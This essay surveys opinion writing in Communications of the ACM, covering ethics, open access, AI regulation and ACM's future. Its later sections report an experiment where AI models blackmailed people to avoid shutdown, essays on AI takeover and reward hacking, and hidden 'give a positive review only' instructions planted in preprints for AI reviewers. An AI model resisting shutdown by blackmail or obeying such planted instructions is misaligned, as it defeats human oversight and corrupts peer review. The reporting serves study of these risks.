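Vardi wrote mainly about the popular view that computing lacked ethics. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected personal data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent. *The Boston Globe* declared that computer science faced an ethics crisis, and universities hurried to launch ethics courses. Vardi doubted that this would help. The fatality rate from car crashes has fallen for over a century, and he credited safer cars and roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving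 laws rather than ethics training for drivers.

Vardi applied the same reasoning to internet companies. They make their money from targeted advertising, which requires them to collect personal data. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff calls this business model "surveillance capitalism". Because it was highly profitable and legal in many countries, Vardi thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give it up. Anyone who found it offensive, he argued, should work for a law against it. Most people find the trade in human organs repugnant, but a ban, rather than their repugnance, stops it. He concluded that computing had a public policy crisis, not an ethics crisis.

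Vardi was right that moral appeals rarely outweigh profit, but his car analogy is flawed because the new courses were for future engineers, who correspond to car designers rather than drivers. He also wrote that the industry had successfully lobbied against regulation for decades, so it is unclear who would get the laws passed. Employees who objected to their companies' conduct might have been useful allies.

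Other columnists gave designers a larger role. In March 2020 Peter Denning, the former editor-in-chief, and Dorothy Denning, a computer security researcher, published "Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence" in Peter Denning's regular column, "The Profession of IT". According to the summary in Communications of the ACM (2020), AI had presented "a raft of dilemmas" that challenge people to decide which values are important in their designs. Choosing a definition of fairness is one example, since each option gives up something that people reasonably want and no formula can make the choice. Like most of the magazine's columns, "Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence" was short, at three pages, and ran without an opposing essay. Its emphasis on design choices is in some tension with Vardi's position, because designers who have to choose between values need some training in how to think about them.

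The same issue included a research article, "Crowdsourcing Moral Machines", about how the public thinks driverless cars should choose between possible victims. Etzioni had dismissed that question as a philosophical thought experiment. Vardi also had a column in the issue. Its title added "But to What End?" to ACM's motto, "Advancing Computing as a Science and Profession".

In early 2022 Vardi wrote in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* that surveillance capitalism is perfectly legal and enormously profitable but unethical. In 2019 he had called criticism of "unethical" business models misguided and left the matter to legislators. He now relied on ACM's code of ethics, which tells computing professionals to support the public good consistently, and thought it would be extremely difficult to argue that surveillance capitalism does so. Companies use AI to match advertisements to people and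 to keep them on social media. Vardi considered machine bias a serious issue but thought this corporate use of AI was a bigger one.

Vardi also criticized ACM in the column. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left the company in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google then fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency suspended Google's sponsorship in response. Vardi had seen almost no other serious discussion within ACM of its relationship with such companies, even though Google funded the $1 million prize for the Turing Award, the society's highest honor. ACM also required people who nominated award candidates to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate had not violated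 its code. Vardi asked how this applied to executives whose companies had unethical business models, but he did not propose an answer.

Vardi kept moving in this direction after Chien's term ended in 2022. In his March 2023 column, *Who Is Responsible Around Here?*, he discussed ChatGPT, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an ACM policy statement. He wanted his colleagues to stop talking about "Responsible AI" and to accept responsibility themselves, beginning with ACM. In a January 2024 column, "Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!", he blamed social media and mobile computing for hate-mongering and a worldwide mental health crisis among young people, though researchers disagree about how much of that crisis social media has caused. On the technology site Slashdot, theodp posted the column for discussion under the title *Blaming Social Media, ACM Publication Argues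 Computing 'Has Blood On Its Hands'*.

In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (January 2025), Vardi withdrew his 2019 verdict. He now believed that computing did have an ethics crisis, though he still wanted laws and regulation to deal with the harm. He explained that his anxiety about computing had grown over five years of columns, yet he had never asked in print whether it was ethical to work for Big Tech.

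Vardi's answer was "It depends". Most people would agree that it is unethical to work for a tobacco company, but technology companies are harder to judge. He gave the example of Uber, which evaded regulations and neglected safety under its co-founder Travis Kalanick. He was sure that many employees had known about the misconduct and stayed. He quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and concluded that Big Tech workers generally do not seem to ask themselves hard questions.

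Vardi presented that conclusion as a belief and cited no survey of workers. His 2022 column is some evidence against it, since he had reported there that many Google employees called the treatment of Gebru's paper unprecedented censorship. In 2018 thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But Vardi could have used Maven to support his new position, because it suggests that employees with ethical objections can sometimes make a company give up legal and profitable work, which he had thought unrealistic in 2019.

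The column seems to have drawn no formal reply in the magazine. No title listed up to November 2025 in dblp's *Communications of the ACM, Volume 68* is plainly a response, although the writer Cory Doctorow published an essay on tech workers that November. Readers discussed the column on Slashdot, where theodp's post, *Communications of the ACM Asks*, drew 71 comments.

### Criticism of ACM in its own magazine

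Vardi had already criticized ACM over open access, which lets anyone read research papers for free. In a column published after June 2020, he used ACM's handling of the issue as an example of a gap between its members and its staff. Cherri Pancake, who had been ACM's president at the time, replied on the next page with *In Response to ‘Vardi’s Insights’*, and Chien added a note below.

Pancake wrote that Vardi had invited her comments but left several factual errors uncorrected. She said his account covered only December 2019 to June 2020, although ACM's Council had discussed a plan for open access as early as 2016. She also denied retracting ACM's opposition to a proposed federal rule on open access. Her letter to the White House science office had maintained that opposition, on the grounds that the timetable was too aggressive and the government had not consulted key stakeholders. In it,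 she regretted only that ACM's earlier statement had emphasized commercial interests over those of nonprofit publishers. She added that the Council decided in June 2020 to speed up a transition already under way and complete it within five years.

Chien praised both writers and said that their columns might reflect different perspectives. But he agreed with Vardi that the interests of members, staff and officers are "not always aligned", and wrote that he saw such differences every day. He did not say who was right about the disputed facts. Pancake's reply partly supports Vardi, since she wrote that the Council had acted on feedback from members, which suggests that members wanted open access sooner than the leadership had planned.

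Pancake was able to reply in the same issue, an opportunity DeMillo and Lipton had wanted from Vardi in 2010, though she was a past president answering a column about her own decisions. ACM made its entire digital library open access in January 2026, about six months after the target date she had announced.

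## Since 2022: generative AI, risk and law under James Larus

### The magazine today

James Larus, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, became editor-in-chief in July 2022. EPFL's announcement, *IC Professor to Lead Premiere Computing Publication*, gave the magazine's monthly readership as more than 100,000 and said Larus would look for ways to strengthen its "relevance and influence". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so nearly all of his term has coincided with the boom in generative AI, systems that produce text, images and computer code.

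CACM is now fully open access. ACM hopes this will attract computer scientists who aren't members and show them what the society offers. Readers must still sign in to comment on articles.

The Viewpoints section is now called Opinion, a name in use on the magazine's website by October 2025. The July masthead (Communications of the ACM, 2026) lists two co-chairs, Jeanna Neefe Matthews and Chiara Renso, and 34 other board members, up from 13 in 2008. The number of columnists has dropped from 15 to nine. Three of the nine, Saurabh Bagchi, Michael Best and Marshall Van Alstyne, also sit on the Opinion board.

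Matthews also co-chairs ACM's Technology Policy Council, which coordinates the society's public policy statements. Matthews therefore helps both to shape ACM's official positions and to choose essays that might criticize them. There is no sign that this has kept critics out, but the harshest criticism of ACM in the July issue came from Larus, who did not need the board's approval.

Larus was still editor-in-chief in July 2026. ACM's *Journals and Magazines EiCs* lists his term as 2022 to 2026, but it also lists Andrew Chien's term as ending in 2020, two years before Chien handed over, so its dates may be unreliable.

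### Misinformation and the case for regulation

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has long doubted that neural networks understand the world, wrote about ChatGPT within two weeks of its release, in a newsletter post that Blog@CACM republished. In *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, Marcus (2022) called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He argued that they often make errors of fact and reasoning, that people can easily automate them to produce misinformation, and that they cost almost nothing to run. He added that errors do not matter to a propagandist who wants to leave people unsure what to trust.

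Marcus gave two recent examples. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for science, three days after releasing it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT because too many were wrong. Marcus feared that bad answers would drive programmers away and kill the site. The number of new questions later collapsed, but largely because programmers began to ask chatbots instead.

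Marcus also compared the $1 million a month that Russian troll farms spent during the 2016 American election with the price of a custom language model, which was under $500,000. This shows that false text was getting cheaper, but propagandists also need people to see it and believe it. He gave no evidence that more false text would change more minds.

Marcus proposed four remedies: bans on misleading automated content, laws that treat malicious mass misinformation like libel, stricter checks on user accounts, and new AI that combines language models with databases and reasoning tools. Developers have since moved toward the last by connecting models to search engines and other software. His post also appeared in print in April 2023.

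By then Marcus had endorsed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. That May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. Marcus then wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton disagreed about how AI works but had the same worries. He wanted governments, companies and scientists to set up a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI. Later that month he testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who endorsed the idea.

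Industry support did not reassure Marcus (2023), who warned in *Controlling AI* of regulatory capture, in which governments write rules that protect established companies and do little for the public. He had watched Altman's body language from three feet away and thought him at least partly sincere, but argued that this did not matter because other companies would act as they pleased. He wanted governments to approve any AI before large-scale release, only after its benefits had been shown to outweigh its risks, and to require independent audits afterwards. He also wanted labels on machine-generated content, strong liability laws, and a rule that developers may use copyrighted work only if its owners opt in.

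Large companies can best afford an approval process, as Adam Thierer had warned in the magazine's 2018 debate. Marcus wanted scientists, ethicists and civil society involved, but did not explain how an approval agency would stay independent once it was dealing with the same few companies every year. He compared AI with pharmaceuticals. But regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so it is much harder to weigh the model's benefits against its risks before release. Audits after release avoid some of this difficulty because auditors can study how people use the system.

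Marcus worried mainly about people who lie on purpose. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, examined a less visible problem, the biases that models pass on in ordinary answers. *Shaping Minds with Machines* (2025), their summary for a law blog at Oxford, describes the models as "societal gatekeepers" that influence decisions in health care, finance and politics. Communications of the ACM (2026) advertised the article on its April cover. Kuenzler and Schmid present it as a review of risks, but it also makes a legal argument. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Study* (2026), they found the European Union's AI Act and other current legislation poorly equipped for the problem.

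The institute claims in its headline that AI can sway voters, which is a stronger claim than saying that models are biased. Any law against such bias would also need a standard of balance. Regulators can check whether a model gives the wrong election date, but they would find it much harder to decide how much space an answer about immigration should give each side, and many people would not trust a government to decide that.

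In June 2026 the magazine also published an article on how American states regulate AI. It ran to ten pages, twice the maximum for an opinion submission.

### Two accounts of how AI could escape control

*Three AI Futures*, a 2025 opinion essay in Communications of the ACM, doubts that superintelligence is near, as Alan Bundy did in 2017. But it considers "human subjugation by uncaring machines" very plausible.

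The essay first rejects the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with superintelligent machines by 2045. It questions three of his assumptions: that language models can develop into general intelligence, that a new technology will always be ready when an old one stops improving, and that a computer can reproduce everything intelligence involves. Common sense is its main example of something nobody knows how to represent in a machine.

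The essay then discusses the writer S.M. Sohn's four levels of automation, in which AI first assists workers, then does their jobs, then runs companies and finally runs governments. Sohn expects abundance, but the essay finds signs of something worse at every level. Automated office systems often shift work from the service department to the people it serves. Customer-service chatbots allow no exceptions and keep callers away from human staff. Some governments use AI to score citizens and punish the disobedient. The essay predicts that as automation spreads, AI systems will run large organizations without human oversight, set their own goals and cut off people who do not comply.

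The essay doesn't explain how bad customer service would lead to machines with their own goals. A company uses a chatbot to keep callers away from staff because it wants to save money, and its managers could reverse that decision at any time. The essay lists 15 current practices that it says make a takeover more likely, including copyright disputes and low pay for the workers who label data. Many of these are real harms, but it is hard to see how they would lead machines to take control. The essay is more convincing when it argues that people could lose control by handing over one decision at a time, even if no machine is superintelligent.

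Its doubts about machine intelligence soon looked too strong. In July 2026, CACM reprinted a blog post by the computer scientist Carlos Baquero that quoted a note Donald Knuth had written in March. Knuth, whom the magazine had interviewed in its relaunch issue, had spent several weeks on an open mathematical problem when Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, solved it. He wrote "Shock! Shock!" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

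Paulo Garcia of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok offered a more technical account in the same issue. His opinion essay, "I, (Language Emulation of) Robot", begins with an experiment in which Anthropic placed several companies' models in a simulated office. Some of the models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Garcia argues that such behavior follows from how language models work.

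Older AI programs used a model of the world to predict the effect of each possible action, then chose actions that scored well on a goal set by the programmer. They could misbehave by finding ways to score well that the programmer had not intended. A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. To turn it into an assistant, developers give it hidden instructions that introduce a conversation between a user and a helpful AI, and the model continues the text. Its training data contain many stories about AI systems that turn on people, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Garcia argues that when the office scenario resembled one of these stories, blackmail was a plausible continuation, and the model did what its training rewarded.

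Garcia concludes that aligning these models with people's moral expectations is not feasible. Training them only on carefully chosen text would work in principle, but they need more text than anyone could assemble that way. He also points out that people can manipulate them through language, so a hostile employee could steer a company's AI system with a cleverly worded email. He wants developers to keep such systems out of critical roles until researchers can analyze how they work internally.

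Garcia's argument depends on the claim that users' responses and the state of the world do not affect a model's reward "in any way". This is true of the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But developers then train it further, rewarding answers that people prefer and actions that complete a task, such as writing code that passes a test. Garcia also writes that models trained on stories of rogue AI will always imitate them, yet the models in Anthropic's experiment did not resort to blackmail in every run.

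Further training does not solve the problem either, because the models in the experiment had already been through it. It can even cause the older problem Garcia describes, since a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. His warning about critical uses therefore still holds, although his explanation covers only part of the danger.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Baquero expected AI agents to produce research faster than human reviewers could read it. Another opinion essay in the July issue, by Zhicheng Lin, showed that some authors were already trying to exploit reviewers' use of AI. Lin searched preprints (papers posted online before publication) and found 18 that contained instructions to language models, hidden from human readers in white text or tiny type. Most of the instructions were variations on "give a positive review only".

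Some defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin answers that an honest trap would not favor the author. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper. This is a good reply, and it does not require him to prove what any author intended.

He cites an experiment in which inserted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, hidden instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. His count is a minimum, because he searched for known phrases and authors may have removed the instructions before posting their papers.

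Lin considers a ban on AI in peer review impractical because editors cannot reliably detect its use. He prefers controlled use, as at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. But his evidence that a few hidden words can change a verdict is a reason to keep AI out of formal reviews until defenses improve.

### AI in two July issues

None of the six items under Viewpoints in July 2008 was about AI. In July 2026, four of the 11 items under Opinion were about AI, counting only those whose title or summary on the contents page mentions AI or language models. The four are one contribution each by Baquero, Garcia and Lin, and a proposal for a national AI workforce program.

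The two totals are not quite comparable, because the 2026 heading also covers the editor's letter, Vardi's column, a career profile and the blog. Without these, the share is three of seven. The rule also leaves out items that discuss AI but do not mention it on the contents page. One is "The Power of 10", in which seven European academics propose ten rules for digital life, modeled on the Ten Commandments, and warn against attributing humanity to machines. Two issues are too few to show a trend, and another pair of months might have given a different result.

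The July 2026 issue had no Point/Counterpoint debate, although Garcia's claim that language models cannot be morally aligned would have suited one. The last such debate on AI may have been the one on regulation in December 2018.

### Larus and Vardi on the future of ACM

In his July 2026 letter, "Wither ACM? Publish and Perish?", Larus questioned the society that publishes the magazine. He had joined ACM as a student because it represented the profession he wanted to belong to, but he no longer felt the same ties. Membership had stayed flat for three decades while computing grew enormously. He thought ACM rarely took positions on important topics, and those it took had not influenced public debate. He wrote that he had "not seen ACM's name" in the "furious debates about the future of AI".

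Larus concluded that ACM had become a publisher. As evidence, he wrote that the Digital Library, its online archive of papers, brought in 77% of its $25.2 million revenue in 2024, while memberships brought in $1.4 million, or 6%. He wanted ACM's leaders either to admit that it was now a publisher or to ask members how to rebuild a professional society.

These figures probably exaggerate his case. Larus took them from an article on the finances of ACM's publications, so the total may leave out much of the society's other income. If ACM still has nearly 90,000 members, as it did in 2008, their dues would total about $3.8 million a year even at the student rate of $42, and the full rate is $99.

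His complaint about AI does not depend on the accounts. ACM was doing something about AI, since the same issue advertised an ACM summit on the subject with speakers including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the United Nations envoy on technology. But a society can host a conference without taking a position. Larus did not mention the magazine's own essays on AI, which are weak evidence of ACM's position because they express their authors' views, not ACM's.

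In "Whither Computing?", his column on the next editorial page, Vardi asked what would become of the field. He had met 20 doctoral students who wondered whether they had been right to choose computer science. They worried about research funding, and about fewer teaching posts if undergraduates stopped enrolling. Vardi had warned about automation's effect on jobs since 2013, and now saw it in his own profession. Senior developers told him that AI tools made them much more productive, but he asked how anyone would become a senior developer if junior jobs disappeared. He also thought that AI had made homework obsolete, and that the public increasingly saw the industry as evil.

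Vardi did not believe this was an ordinary downturn like the one after the dot-com crash. Some of his evidence is ambiguous. The software job advertisements he cited peaked around mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have started their decline, though it may have prevented a recovery. He proposed a broad discussion modeled on an ACM task force that studied the movement of computing jobs abroad in 2005 and 2006.

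ACM was changing its leaders at the time. Its vice-president, Elisa Bertino, was elected president and called this "a pivotal moment for computing" (Purdue University, *Elisa Bertino elected as ACM President*). ACM then named Alison Derbenwick Miller, who had co-chaired its Education Board, as chief executive from 3 August (ACM, 2026). Both knew the society well, which may help them change it, but neither was one of the practitioners who, according to Larus, never bother to join.

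*Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), posted on 9 July on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, replied to both columns. It agreed that ACM had not been a true professional society for a long time. ACM holds no annual meeting for the whole field and shares its role with several other organizations, including the Computing Research Association, which takes the lead on research. The post argued that this arrangement had worked well while computing was growing, but that AI was now forcing computer scientists to rethink how they do research, publish and teach. One reader commented that AI could cause ACM to fold, and asked what would happen to the staff of its journals. Another complained that ACM was giving all its intellectual property away to AI companies.
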